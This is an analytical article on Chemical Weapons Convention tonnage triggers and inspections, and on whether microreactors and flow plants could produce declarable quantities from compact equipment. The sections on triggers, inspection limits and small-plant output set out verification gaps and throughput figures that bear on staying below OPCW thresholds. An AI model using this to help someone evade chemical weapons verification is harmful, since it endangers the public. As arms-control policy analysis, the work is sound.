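# Microreactors, flow chemistry and tonnage triggers in chemical weapons verification, with the parallel to AI training-compute thresholds

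## What do the Chemical Weapons Convention's tonnage triggers count?

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and has 193 member states. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, implements it. The OPCW's work includes checking that the civilian chemical industry isn't making weapons. It can't visit every plant, so the Convention sets tonnage triggers, which are annual quantities of chemicals above which a government must declare a plant or let inspectors in.

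Chemists have worried for more than twenty years that small plants could make dangerous amounts of chemicals while staying below the Convention's tonnage triggers, or without looking like weapons plants. The International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry raised this concern in a report for the OPCW, *Impact of Scientific Developments on the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Parshall, Pearson and colleagues, 2002). The report warned that automated microreactors, which have channels about a millimetre wide or less, could produce substantial quantities from a fairly small plant. How much this matters depends on what the triggers measure.

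### The ban and the lists

The ban itself has no minimum quantity. Under Article II of the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, a toxic chemical or an ingredient for one is a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for permitted purposes and its type and quantity fit those purposes. This rule is called the general purpose criterion. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement.

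Whether a chemical counts as a weapon under the Convention depends on its purpose and whether the amount fits that purpose. A few grams of nerve agent made for a murder are a chemical weapon. Chlorine stored at a waterworks isn't one, even at several tonnes, though it becomes one if somebody packs it into a bomb to gas people.

That rule works well as law and badly as a guide for inspectors, who can't look into the intentions of every laboratory and factory. Routine checking therefore rests on something cruder: three lists of chemicals, called schedules, and a catch-all class of plants. Rautenbach and Kumar, in *Chemical Weapons Convention*, a chapter by two OPCW staff members, summarise the lists by risk and peaceful use:

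- Schedule 1 holds chemicals that pose a high risk and have little or no peaceful use, such as sarin, ricin and mustard gas.
- Schedule 2 holds chemicals that pose a significant risk and that industry doesn't make in large commercial quantities. Some have modest uses in textile dyeing or as flame retardants.
- Schedule 3 holds chemicals that pose a risk but that industry may make in bulk. Phosgene, which goes into plastics, is one.

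Each schedule has a part A for toxic chemicals and a part B for precursors, the ingredients from which someone could make them.

The schedules don't define a chemical weapon, as Rautenbach and Kumar note, though people often take them for a list of what the Convention bans. Parshall and colleagues called them "far from comprehensive", since they omit many toxic chemicals that chemists already knew about. An unlisted poison made as a weapon is just as illegal as sarin, but inspectors are less likely to look for it.

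The catch-all class, "other chemical production facilities", covers plants that make large amounts of unscheduled discrete organic chemicals (roughly, any single identifiable carbon compound that isn't on one of the Convention's lists). Plants fall into this class even if their products raise no suspicion. India's national authority for the Convention, NACWC, says in its guidance that governments have to declare these plants because they could easily be misused to make chemical weapons. A lower declaration trigger applies to products containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, elements also found in nerve agents and mustard gas.

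### The triggers

The figures below come from Parts VII to IX of the treaty's Verification Annex. The table omits Schedule 1 chemicals because they fall under a much tighter regime, with caps on how much a country may hold or make.

| Class of chemical | Annual amount that counts | Government must declare above | OPCW can routinely inspect above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2A, starred (only BZ, an incapacitating agent) | Produced, processed or consumed | 1 kg | 10 kg |
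| Schedule 2A, all others | Produced, processed or consumed | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2B | Produced, processed or consumed | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Produced | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unscheduled discrete organic chemicals, total for the site | Produced by synthesis | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| One unscheduled discrete organic chemical containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, at a single plant | Produced by synthesis | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

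The largest declaration trigger is 200,000 times the smallest. A site that produces a few kilograms of BZ in a year must be declared, while a maker of ordinary organic chemicals can produce 150 tonnes a year without declaring anything to the OPCW, provided the chemicals contain no phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine.

A site's tonnage can also be high enough to require a declaration but too low for routine inspections. For Schedule 2 chemicals, the declaration triggers are one-tenth of the inspection levels, according to the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), a guide for British companies. A site that makes 5 tonnes of a Schedule 2 precursor in a year has to file a declaration, but inspectors have no right to visit it routinely.

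The trigger quantities in force today are also the ones that took effect in 1997, though proposals to revise them exist. The OPCW edition of the treaty opens with a list of the changes it incorporates, including new Schedule 1 entries that took effect in 2020 and a relaxed notice rule for tiny medical transfers of one toxin. None of the listed changes affects a figure in the table.

### Output, capacity and size

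The triggers count the amount of a chemical per calendar year. For Schedule 2 chemicals, they cover production, processing and consumption, which the treaty defines separately. Production means forming the chemical in a reaction. Processing means a physical step, such as purifying it or mixing it into a product. Consumption means turning it into something else by a reaction. A factory that buys a Schedule 2 chemical and converts all of it into a harmless product still has to report if the amount is large enough. For Schedule 3 and unscheduled chemicals, only production counts.

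The triggers also cover different years. A Schedule 2 site must be declared if it passed the trigger in any of the past three years or is expected to pass it next year. For Schedule 3 the window is last year and next year, and for unscheduled chemicals it is last year only. This greatly affects how soon the OPCW learns of new production. If a company decides mid-year to start making a Schedule 2 chemical above the trigger, its government must tell the OPCW at least five days before work begins. But a new plant for unscheduled organics that opened on 1 January 2026 would first appear in the annual update due by the end of March 2027, about fifteen months later.

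The treaty defines capacity as the amount of a specific chemical that a facility could make in a year, normally its best demonstrated output when operators run it for maximum quantity. None of the triggers in the table depends on capacity. A plant that could make 500 tonnes of unscheduled organics but made 150 last year falls below the 200-tonne line.

The Convention does use production capacity elsewhere. Governments must report the capacity of each declared Schedule 2 plant. On a first visit, inspectors consider that capacity, and how readily the site could be converted to make toxic chemicals, when deciding how closely to monitor it. Capacity is also part of the definition of a "chemical weapons production facility". States had to declare such facilities and then destroy or convert them. The definition excludes facilities with a capacity of less than 1 tonne a year, though producing chemical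 weapons in one is still illegal.

The industrial triggers do not depend on equipment size. Parts VII to IX set no limit on the volume of a reactor, the number of reactors or the floor space of a plant. They also do not distinguish batch production, in which workers fill a vessel, run the reaction and empty it, from flow chemistry, in which pumps push the ingredients continuously through a tube or channel. A plant that fits on a bench therefore has the same duties as one that fills a hall if both have the same annual output of the same chemical.

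A reactor's small size does not exempt it from the triggers, though people sometimes describe the microreactor problem as if it did. A bench-sized line that makes 40 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical in a year must be declared, just like a conventional plant that makes 40 tonnes. The concern must therefore be either that an output well below the trigger is already dangerous, or that compact, adaptable equipment is harder for satellites, neighbours or inspectors to recognise. These two claims need separate evidence.

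### Declarations and routine inspections

The system starts with companies reporting to their own government, which sends their declarations to the OPCW. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs much of this process. A notice on BIS's *Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* page gives makers of unscheduled organics until 14 December 2026 to file a "change in inspection status" if they won't synthesise more than 200 tonnes this year. A site's exposure to inspection can therefore change from year to year with its orders, even if its equipment stays the same.

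The detail required in a declaration depends on the class of plant. For a Schedule 2 plant, the declaration includes the owner, the building, the main activities, whether the plant is dedicated or multipurpose, its capacity, and the quantities and purposes of each declared chemical. For a site that makes unscheduled organics, the government gives the name, the address, the main activities, the approximate number of plants and a rough output range, such as "1,000 to 10,000 tonnes". It doesn't have to name the chemicals or describe the equipment. The OPCW can therefore know that a flexible organic plant exists at an address without knowing whether it contains large tanks or a rack of flow reactors.

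Trade figures provide a partial cross-check. Governments also report national totals for Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals, including imports and exports by country. The OPCW compares the importer's and exporter's figures and, as Rautenbach and Kumar describe, writes to both governments when they don't match. Mismatches are a long-standing problem, and many of the causes Rautenbach and Kumar list are mundane, such as clerical errors, confusion over units, and shipments that leave in December and arrive in January.

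Routine inspections vary in the same way as declarations. The OPCW gives at least 48 hours' notice of a Schedule 2 inspection. The team can stay for up to 96 hours, has a right to relevant records, and takes samples to check for undeclared scheduled chemicals. It also checks that the declared quantities are right and that nobody has diverted the material. The terms are lighter for the catch-all class. Part IX of the Annex, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site reproduces as *Regime for Other Chemical Production Facilities*, provides for at least 120 hours' notice and a visit of no more than 24 hours. Inspectors see records only where they and the host government agree that this would help, and sampling is optional. Schedule 3 inspections follow the same timetable. The particular aim in both cases is to confirm that the site isn't making any Schedule 1 chemical.

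A day is probably not enough for that. Parshall and colleagues assessed the standard portable method, gas chromatography with mass spectrometry, which separates a sample into its components and identifies each one by its mass. They judged that inspectors could use it effectively if they had time to set up and validate the equipment and prepare the samples. Schedule 2 inspections allowed enough time for this, they found, but the 24-hour visits did not. Instruments have improved since 2002, but the 24-hour limit hasn't changed.

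Passing a trigger makes an inspection possible, but most declared sites in a large chemical-producing country won't be inspected in a given year. For the lower-risk sites, which are Schedule 3 and other chemical production facilities, a country can receive a combined total of three inspections a year plus 5 per cent of the number of such sites it declares, up to a maximum of 20. A country with 100 of these sites can therefore receive at most eight inspections a year, and one with 1,000 can receive at most 20.

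### Where the treaty does limit equipment

A state may make Schedule 1 chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and it may never hold more than 1 tonne of them in total or acquire more than 1 tonne in a year. It must make them at one approved site, the "single small-scale facility", with a few exceptions. One other facility may make up to 10 kg a year for protective purposes, and approved facilities may each make up to 10 kg a year for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes. Laboratories that synthesise less than 100 g a year for those civilian purposes need not declare anything, but the general purpose criterion still applies to any amount they make.

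The treaty limits the single small-scale facility's hardware as well as its output. Part VI, paragraph 9 of the OPCW text requires reaction vessels in production lines "not configurated for continuous operation". No vessel may exceed 100 litres, and the combined volume of all vessels larger than 5 litres may not exceed 500 litres. Inspectors check these limits on their first visit, then monitor the facility through further inspections and on-site instruments.

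The rule needs both its limits on vessel volume and its exclusion of continuous operation. A batch vessel's volume limits what it can make in one filling, so capping the vessels restrains how fast a facility could build up a stock. In a flow reactor, fresh material enters as product leaves, so even a very small reactor can produce a great deal of chemical over a year. A microreactor holds far less than 5 litres, so it wouldn't count towards the 500-litre total. Only the wording about continuous operation keeps it out of the facility.

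Paragraph 9 applies to only one facility per country, and the rest of the system has nothing similar. The 10 kg sites have a cap on output but no rule about vessels, and Parts VII to IX let companies run continuous lines, as much of the bulk chemical industry does. The Convention therefore has a working limit on equipment, written with continuous production in mind, but it covers only a handful of government-approved sites that inspectors already watch closely.

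### Sites that nobody declared

Routine inspections can't find a secret plant, because the OPCW picks from the sites that governments have declared. Any member state that suspects a breach can request a challenge inspection at any site in another member state, declared or not.

The timetable is deliberately tight. According to a leaflet for industry on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council has twelve hours to block an inspection request, and three-quarters of its members must find the request frivolous, abusive or outside the Convention's scope. The inspected country gets twelve hours' notice before the team lands. Under the treaty provisions reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, it must then bring the inspectors to the edge of the site within 36 hours of their arrival. The US regulations from BIS say the inspection can last up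 to 84 hours unless both sides agree to extend it.

No tonnage figure limits where a challenge inspection team can go, so an inspection can in principle cover a small undeclared flow plant as well as a large one. But requesting one is a serious political step, and officials and analysts have long worried that challenge inspections will stop deterring anyone if states don't use them. A request also requires a government that already suspects a particular site and is willing to accuse another member state over it.

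## How do microreactors work, and which reactions suit them?

Flow production is not new. Bulk chemicals come from large, dedicated continuous plants (Doyle, 2021, *Development of Micro to Milli-Scale Multiphase Reactors With and Without Solids*). Makers of drugs and other fine chemicals, which sell in smaller amounts, mostly stayed with batch vessels. A batch vessel is flexible, and several products can easily share it (Kashid, Renken and Kiwi-Minsker, 2015, *Overview of Micro Reaction Engineering*).

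The newer idea is to run the reaction in a very narrow tube. Kashid and colleagues trace the approach to a group at the British company ICI in the late 1970s, which wanted to shrink equipment by several orders of magnitude without losing output. The narrow channel explains nearly all of the technology's strengths, as well as its worst problem, which is that solids block the channel.

### From pump to product

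In a flow plant with two liquid ingredients, a pump draws each ingredient from its own tank at a steady rate. The ratio between the two pump speeds sets the proportions, so if one pump drifts by 5 per cent, the proportions are wrong for as long as the drift lasts. In batch production, a worker measures out the ingredients once, when loading the vessel.

The streams meet in a mixer, which replaces the stirrer of a batch vessel. The mixer can be as simple as a T-junction or can contain obstacles that fold the liquids into each other. The mixture then flows through the channel while a heating or cooling fluid runs along the outside of the channel walls. The time the mixture spends in the channel, called the residence time, is the channel's volume divided by the flow rate. At 50 millilitres a minute, a 100-millilitre channel has a residence time of two minutes.

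The contents of a vessel all change together over time, whereas a mixture flowing through a tube changes along the tube's length and keeps the same composition at any one point. *Will the next generation of chemical plants be in miniaturized flow reactors?* (Monbaliu and Legros, 2023) suggests that this difference may be the most confusing part of flow chemistry for newcomers. It also means that a sensor halfway along the tube always measures the reaction at the same stage, so operators can spot a fault within minutes and adjust a pump.

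Many reactions need a quench, a step that stops them before the product reacts further. Quenching a large vessel takes time, and the product keeps reacting while operators add the quenching liquid or cool the contents. In a flow plant, a stream of quenching liquid joins the mixture at the end of the channel, so every portion is quenched after the same reaction time.

The product then has to be separated from its solvent and by-products by settling, filtering, crystallising or evaporating, much as in a batch plant. Some flow plants put fairly ordinary laboratory equipment in the middle of the line. *A field guide to flow chemistry for synthetic organic chemists* (Capaldo, Wen and Noël, 2023) reviews a drug process from the American company Eli Lilly in which an automated 20-litre evaporator swaps one solvent for another between two reactions.

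Operators start collecting product once the plant has settled down, since the first material out is usually off-specification. *Advances in solid handling for continuous flow synthesis of specialty chemicals* (Johnston, Peme and colleagues, 2026) covers one reactor that settled within about one residence time, in that case 12 minutes. After that, the plant makes product until the pumps stop. The 100-millilitre channel above would pass 72 litres of liquid in a day, with never more than 100 millilitres reacting at once, though the tanks at either end may hold much more.

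### Surface, heat and mixing

Each metre of a tube of diameter *d* has a wall area of π*d* and a volume of π*d*²/4. The wall area per unit of volume is therefore 4/*d*, so halving the diameter doubles the wall area in contact with each litre of liquid.

Mixing depends even more strongly on size. Liquid in a narrow channel flows without turbulence, so two streams side by side mix mainly by diffusion, the random movement of molecules. This takes roughly *d*²/*D*, where *D* is the diffusion coefficient. For a small molecule in a thin liquid such as water, *D* is about 10⁻⁹ m² per second, which gives these rough figures.

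| Width | Wall area per cubic metre of liquid | Time to mix by diffusion alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 mm | 40,000 m² | 10 seconds |
| 1 mm | 4,000 m² | 17 minutes |
| 1 cm | 400 m² | 28 hours |
| 1 m (a vessel) | 4 m² | 32 years |

The areas agree reasonably well with published values. Kashid and colleagues report up to 50,000 m² per cubic metre for microdevices and rarely more than 100 for ordinary laboratory and production vessels.

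The wall matters because heat leaves through it. The rate of cooling per unit volume is *U* × *a* × Δ*T*, where *U* measures how easily heat crosses the wall, *a* is the wall area per unit volume, and Δ*T* is the temperature difference between the mixture and the coolant. Suppose that *U* is 1,000 watts per square metre per degree for both the metre-wide vessel and the 1 mm tube, and that the coolant is 10 °C colder than the mixture. The vessel then loses 40 watts per litre, and the tube loses 40 kilowatts per litre. If a litre of mixture gives off 100 kilojoules as it reacts, the vessel takes about 42 minutes to remove that heat and the tube takes 2.5 seconds.

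That comparison leaves out the rise in *U* as channels narrow, which widens the microreactor's advantage. Kashid and colleagues give figures of up to 25,000 in microdevices against less than 2,000 in conventional heat exchangers. The comparison also leaves out the cooling coils that real vessels often have inside them in addition to a cooled wall, but these do not close a thousandfold gap.

Chemists using batch vessels control reactions that release a lot of heat by diluting the mixture or adding one ingredient slowly, sometimes over hours. This slows the reaction to a rate at which the vessel can cool it. A narrow channel removes heat faster, so the reaction can run closer to its natural speed.

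Streams in a plain tube 1 mm wide take 17 minutes to mix, which is far too long for a fast reaction. Flow reactors therefore rely on a mixer at the entrance, which splits and folds the streams into thin layers. Mixing time is proportional to the square of the distance, so layers 0.03 mm thick mix in about a second. Specialised devices are much faster. Capaldo and colleagues describe a 25-nanolitre chip that mixes its streams in well under a millisecond, quickly enough to catch a short-lived molecule before it rearranges.

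Whether a microreactor helps depends on how fast the reaction is compared with mixing and cooling. Kashid and colleagues put mixing and heat transfer in conventional reactors at about 1 to 100 seconds. Reactions take anything from milliseconds to hours. A mixing time of 30 seconds makes little difference to a reaction that takes five hours, but a reaction that takes a tenth of a second will finish where the ingredients first meet, before they are evenly mixed. Kashid and colleagues propose microreactors for reactions that take less than a second and release more than 50 kilojoules per mole, though they add that better mixing can help slower reactions too.

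### What drug makers do with it

The American company Merck ran into the mixing problem with verubecestat, an Alzheimer's drug that later failed in trials. One step joined two molecules at about −60 °C and yielded 73 per cent in batch. Slow mixing gave the product time to react with the unreacted starting material. Capaldo and colleagues report that Merck's chemists moved the step into a tube containing mixing elements, which favoured the reaction they wanted over the side reaction. The first set-up made 5 grams an hour, and a few years later the company ran the process in a pilot plant.

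Slow reactions can also benefit, because a narrow tube easily withstands high pressure. Under pressure, a solvent stays liquid far above its normal boiling point, where reactions go much faster. Making an ingredient of the epilepsy drug rufinamide took 28 hours at 135 °C in batch, but ten minutes at 210 °C in flow. In an extreme case from Kashid and colleagues, a reaction that takes nine weeks at room temperature finished in 30 seconds in a hot, pressurised microreactor. This only works for products that survive the heat, and many products break down.

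The small volume matters most for hazardous reactions. If a vessel holding several cubic metres overheats, all of its contents can boil over or explode, whereas a burst channel releases only its own contents and whatever the pumps deliver before they stop. Chemists can also connect two reactors so that the first makes an unstable substance and the second uses it up seconds later, which means nobody has to store or transport it. Monbaliu and Legros describe this arrangement, a "chemical generator", as a way to use explosive intermediates that wouldn't be allowed in a conventional plant.

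Connecting reactors can also save a lot of time. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran all seven steps of making the antibiotic linezolid in one connected line, with no purification in between. The material spent 27 minutes inside, compared with more than 60 hours for the batch route. This was a laboratory demonstration, with an output of 816 milligrams an hour. Eli Lilly worked at a larger scale, making kilograms of the cancer drug candidate prexasertib in equipment that fits in standard laboratory fume hoods. Capaldo and colleagues say plants of this kind can reach several kilograms a day.

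### How to make more

The easiest way to make more product with a flow reactor is to run it longer. Engineers can also widen the channel or run many channels side by side ("numbering-up").

Numbering-up keeps each channel at the dimensions that worked in the laboratory, so nobody has to redesign the reaction for a bigger vessel, which is a slow and expensive part of ordinary chemical development. The difficulty is supplying liquid to all the channels. Giving each one its own pumps and flow meters raises the cost with every channel added. If the channels share a pump, the liquid has to divide evenly between them, and it tends not to.

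At a given pressure, the smooth flow through a tube varies with the fourth power of its diameter. A channel that is 5 per cent too narrow, because of a machining error or a film of dirt, therefore takes 19 per cent less liquid. The liquid stays in the channel about 11 per cent longer than it should, and if the reaction deposits any solid, the channel gets narrower still. Kashid and colleagues say that poor design can make the flows in different channels differ by more than a factor of four. The number of channels can also become impractically large. In *Flow chemistry, how to bring it to industrial scale?*, Reintjens, Ager and de Vries of the Dutch company DSM calculated that a plant making 10,000 tonnes would need over a million channels.

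Widening the channel also has drawbacks. Doubling the diameter halves the wall area per litre and makes diffusion take four times as long. But it greatly reduces the pressure needed to pump the liquid. With a watery liquid and a two-minute residence time, the same 100-millilitre reactor would be 127 metres long as a 1 mm tube and need about 43 bar. As a 2 mm tube, it would be 32 metres long and need less than 1 bar. The wider tube is also cheaper to make and harder to block.

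Industry has mostly taken this approach. The Swiss manufacturer Lonza, which makes drug ingredients for other companies, started a microreactor project in 2003. By 2013 its flow specialist, Dominique Roberge, was advising designers to avoid parallel channels. *Lonza 'Factory of Tomorrow' for Flow Processes and MicroReactors* (Roberge, 2013) recommends single channels 0.5 to 2 mm wide that carry 15 to 600 millilitres a minute. PharmTech describes a Lonza stack of plates in which the mixture starts in a tiny channel, while it gives off most of its heat, and moves into larger ones as the reaction slows. In an interview with the Flow Chemistry Network (2023), Roberge called the idea of simply adding microreactors in parallel "compelling" but "not always practical".

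*Scale-up of micro- and milli-reactors* (Dong, Wen and colleagues, 2021) calls scaling up "a daunting challenge" but concludes that the increases industry needs are within reach when engineers combine the two methods. A factory in Shaoxing, China, shows what the combination can look like. In September 2016 the factory, which makes medical ingredients, started up a reactor from the German firm Ehrfeld Mikrotechnik for a reaction that gives off a lot of heat. According to Ehrfeld (2020), the reactor has six units in a row, each with 154 parallel channels measuring 18 by 3 mm. The assembly is 7.5 metres long and holds about 40 litres. It replaced about 20 batch vessels, which had a total volume of about 50 cubic metres, and doubled the plant's capacity.

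These are the manufacturer's figures for its showcase project, so they probably represent the technology at its best. Still, the reacting volume fell more than a thousandfold. The channels are also too large to be called micro by any normal definition. An 18 by 3 mm slot has about 780 m² of wall per cubic metre, roughly a fifth of what a 1 mm tube has, but that was evidently enough.

### Who has adopted it

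Batch vessels still dominate the manufacture of fine chemicals and drugs, Roberge said in the 2023 interview, and companies stick with batch even where flow has obvious benefits. A drug maker that changes its process late risks new impurities in the product and has to deal with the regulators again, so flow is most likely to be adopted when chemists consider it from the start. Monbaliu and Legros attribute part of the shift towards flow in production to encouragement from the US Food and Drug Administration.

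Growth has been fastest in Asia. Roberge was surprised that equipment suppliers were expanding mainly in India and China. In CHEManager's *Can Flow Chemistry Replace Batch Processes?*, the head of Ehrfeld Mikrotechnik similarly complained about Europe's slowness.

Practitioners' advice has become more selective since the early hope of shrinking whole factories. *Flow chemistry basics, use case I* (Roberge, 2026), presented at a Swiss training seminar in June 2026, teaches a "toolbox" in which the chemist picks a plate reactor, a coiled tube or a chain of stirred tanks according to the reaction's speed, the number of phases and the possible side reactions. This approach uses miniaturisation only where it clearly helps.

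Research equipment has advanced faster than factory equipment. Laboratories can now buy flow reactors as modules, or build them from 3D-printed parts and cheap electronics, which Capaldo and colleagues say has made the technology more affordable and easier to start using. Some groups have built fully automated "self-driving" laboratories, in which software chooses an experiment, pumps and sensors carry it out, and the software uses the result to choose the next one. *Autonomous microfluidic labs* (Damir, Delgado-Licona and colleagues, 2026) cites a system called AlphaFlow that explored more than 9,000 sets of reaction conditions within 1,000 hours to improve the optical properties of quantum dots, which are tiny semiconductor crystals.

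Flow suits self-driving laboratories because changing a pump speed changes the experiment, but Damir and colleagues report that most of these laboratories use batch equipment. Flow systems clog, their pumps drift and their sensors get dirty. They can also cost more to set up, although 3D printing is bringing the price down. Reaction volumes are typically nanolitres to microlitres, so these laboratories mostly produce data, and making kilograms still requires building a plant.

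### Solids and slow reactions

Many useful reactions involve a solid, which can block a millimetre-wide channel and end the run. The solid may be an ingredient or catalyst that doesn't dissolve, a product that crystallises, or a by-product such as common salt. Solids hardly matter in a stirred vessel and can even help, since filtering them off is a convenient way to purify the product.

Johnston and colleagues describe how the blockages form. Particles smaller than about a hundredth of a millimetre clump together, while those above a tenth of a millimetre sink and collect wherever the flow is slow. Needle-shaped crystals lock together at bends and valves. Some solids build up on the wall, which narrows the channel and raises the pressure. Solids also cause trouble in the piston and syringe pumps that give flow chemistry its precision, because these pumps have narrow passages and valves of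 their own. Diluting everything until the solid dissolves works, but Johnston and colleagues consider it impractical for industry because it takes so much solvent.

Slow reactions need very long channels. At 50 millilitres a minute, a reaction that takes two hours requires a 6-litre channel, which as a 1 mm tube would be 7.6 kilometres long. Heat and pressure can sometimes cut the time, as they did for rufinamide. Otherwise a wider tube or a tank makes more sense, and if the reaction also gives off little heat, the chemist has little reason to switch from a batch vessel.

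### How many reactions fit?

In two surveys, chemists judged most of the processes they examined unsuitable for microreactors. Chemists at Lonza reported in 2005 that 63 per cent of 86 industrial processes were unsuitable. Zaugg, Ducry and Curty (2013), three chemists at Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats, assessed 81 of their own standard batch procedures in *Microreactor Technology in Warfare Agent Chemistry* and judged 25 per cent suitable. They ruled out 66 per cent because of solids and the other 9 per cent because the reactions were too slow.

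They concluded that microreactors are a good alternative to batch processing in a few areas of chemistry but have no benefits in classic warfare chemistry, because many of its reactions produce a solid.

Another Lonza figure in circulation is much more optimistic. *Microreactor Technology* (2006), a conference summary by the company, states that half of the reactions in the fine chemical and pharmaceutical industry could benefit from a continuous process based mainly on microreactors. This appears to conflict with the 63 per cent figure.

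Lonza sorted reactions by speed into those that finish within a second, those that take up to ten minutes, and slower ones. By this sort of test, about half of all reactions could benefit from microreactors, according to GlobalSpec's *Green Chemistry and Engineering*. But only about 20 per cent of all reactions were also practical with the equipment of the time. The other 30 per cent involved solids or several phases, which that equipment could not handle.

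The 63 per cent also fits if it counts all barred processes, regardless of speed. That would leave 37 per cent open, and if half of those are fast enough to justify using a microreactor, the result is 18.5 per cent, close to GlobalSpec's figure. This reconstruction assumes that solids are about as common in fast reactions as in slow ones. If it's right, the surveys agree fairly well. Lonza could use microreactors for about a fifth of its reactions and Spiez for a quarter, and solids were the main obstacle for both.

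A weakness of both surveys is that they looked at recipes written for batch processes. A chemist who writes a procedure for a flask has no reason to avoid solids, and may welcome them. Three years after its survey, Lonza's own team warned in *Microreactor Technology in the Fine Chemical and Pharmaceutical Industry* (2008) that the analysis was a snapshot based on batch technology and should not be used to forecast how many reactions would eventually work in microreactors.

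Equipment for handling solids has improved a good deal since then. Some reactors shake a row of small connected cells, others push the liquid back and forth past baffles, and others spread it over a spinning disc. Johnston and colleagues report that a shaken reactor ran for up to ten hours without clogging while making an ingredient of the antiviral drug remdesivir from undissolved starting materials. A 19-millilitre spinning-disc reactor made a dye that forms as a solid, at a rate equivalent to 684 grams a day. Chains of stirred tanks are an older option, and Cherkasov, Adams and colleagues (2022), in *Continuous stirred tank reactors in fine chemical synthesis*, say they "excel at solid handling". Several of them work for a company that sells such reactors, but Roberge's toolbox also includes the tanks.

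So the surveys are partly out of date. A reaction that forms a solid may now be able to run continuously, and repeating either survey with today's equipment would probably exclude fewer reactions, though it is hard to say how many fewer. Johnston and colleagues still call solids "a major challenge" in 2026 and find that no single approach works for everything. The successes they describe mostly lasted hours, whereas a production plant may have to run for weeks. Most of the reactors that cope with solids also add moving parts or roomier chambers, which makes them less like the cheap, simple microchannel the surveys were based on. The finding that plain, narrow channels handle solids poorly has held up well.

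A count of reactions is also a poor guide to whole products, because most complex chemicals take several steps to make. If a quarter of reactions suit microreactors and the steps are independent, the chance that all three steps of a three-step route suit them is less than 2 per cent. Real steps aren't independent, and chemists can run one step in flow and the others in ordinary batch vessels, as drug companies often do. But the batch equipment makes the plant larger.

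## How does the output of a small flow plant compare with the triggers?

Parshall and colleagues wrote in 2002 that a fist-sized reactor with liquid flowing through it at 1 millilitre a second "can potentially produce 30 tons of material per year" if it runs continuously under computer control. Governments must declare a plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical, so a single reactor of this size might reach an industrial trigger.

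### Checking the 30 tons

A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so at 1 millilitre a second the reactor passes about 31.5 cubic metres of liquid a year. That weighs about 31.5 tonnes if the liquid is as dense as water. To yield 30 tonnes of product, the liquid leaving the reactor has to be nearly pure product, and the pumps have to run almost without stopping all year.

Parshall and colleagues state that the reactor has to run continuously but don't mention how pure the stream must be, though the word "potentially" may be there to cover that. The word "material" also allows a duller reading. If it means everything that flows out, solvent included, the figure is right as it stands, but it isn't a tonnage of product, which is what the production triggers count. For the product, the formula is:

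annual output = flow rate × product concentration × running time

Take a harmless liquid, made in one reaction from ingredients dissolved in a solvent. Suppose that each millilitre leaving the reactor carries 0.2 grams of product, a concentration of about 20 per cent. Suppose also that the line runs for 80 per cent of the year, or 292 days, and that cleaning, repairs and late deliveries take up the rest. Then:

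1 ml/s × 0.2 g/ml × 25.2 million s ≈ 5 million g, or 5 tonnes

That is a sixth of the 2002 figure. Neither the 20 per cent nor the 80 per cent is a measured average, so this table shows how the result changes under other assumptions. All the figures are for the same flow of 1 millilitre a second.

| Product in each millilitre | Running all year | Running 80% of the year | One daytime shift (2,000 hours a year) |
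|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 g (nearly pure) | 30 tonnes | 24 tonnes | 6.8 tonnes |
| 0.5 g | 16 tonnes | 13 tonnes | 3.6 tonnes |
| 0.2 g | 6.3 tonnes | 5 tonnes | 1.4 tonnes |
| 0.05 g | 1.6 tonnes | 1.3 tonnes | 0.4 tonnes |

Thirty tonnes is an upper limit. A few reactions between two liquids need no solvent and could come close to it, but most need some, and a reaction that tends to form solids may need a lot.

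Drug makers' laboratory lines produce far less than this. The connected line for the antibiotic linezolid, at 816 milligrams an hour, would make about 7 kilograms if it ran for a full year. Merck's first set-up for verubecestat, at 5 grams an hour, would make 44 kilograms. These lines make complicated molecules that patients take in small doses, so nobody designed them for tonnage. For production, Lonza's flow specialist recommends single channels that carry up to 600 millilitres a minute, ten times the flow in the 2002 example. On the assumptions above, one such channel would make 50 tonnes a year.

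Parshall and colleagues may have overstated their particular reactor's output by a factor of six, but they were right that a reactor one person can carry could make 30 tonnes of a suitable product a year. At 20 per cent concentration and 80 per cent running time, that output takes a flow of 6 millilitres a second instead of 1. If the reaction needs one minute, the channel has to hold 360 millilitres instead of 60, roughly the volume of a drinks can instead of an egg. Parshall and colleagues also wrote that running several small reactors in parallel was already well demonstrated, and running six would be manageable.

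### A 60-millilitre reactor against a 100-litre vessel

A flow reactor's volume is its flow rate multiplied by its residence time. At 1 millilitre a second, a one-minute reaction needs 60 millilitres, a ten-minute reaction needs 600 millilitres, and a two-hour reaction needs 7.2 litres, which is much larger than a fist. The 2002 example therefore holds only for reactions that finish within a few minutes and don't clog the channel.

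An ordinary 100-litre batch vessel filled 150 times a year handles 15 cubic metres of liquid. The 60-millilitre reactor has about 1/1,700 of that vessel's volume but handles 25 cubic metres a year when it runs 80 per cent of the time.

The reason is that the flow reactor's contents change every minute, or about 420,000 times in 292 days, while the vessel's contents change 150 times. Workers have to fill, heat, cool, empty and clean the vessel for each batch, even if the reaction takes only a minute.

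A hundred and fifty fillings a year is slow, at about one every two and a half days. A plant that filled its vessel three times a day for 300 days would handle 90 cubic metres. To match the flow line's 25 cubic metres, a batch plant would need a vessel of 168 litres at the slower pace or 28 litres at the faster one. The flow reactor is therefore between 470 and 2,800 times smaller than the equivalent batch vessel. The factory in Shaoxing replaced about 50 cubic metres of batch vessels with 40 litres of channels, a reduction of about 1,250 times, which gives the estimate some support.

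The 168-litre batch vessel holds less than an oil drum, and a batch plant making 5 tonnes a year could fit in a modest workshop. Replacing the vessel with an egg-sized reactor therefore shrinks a part of the plant that was already small.

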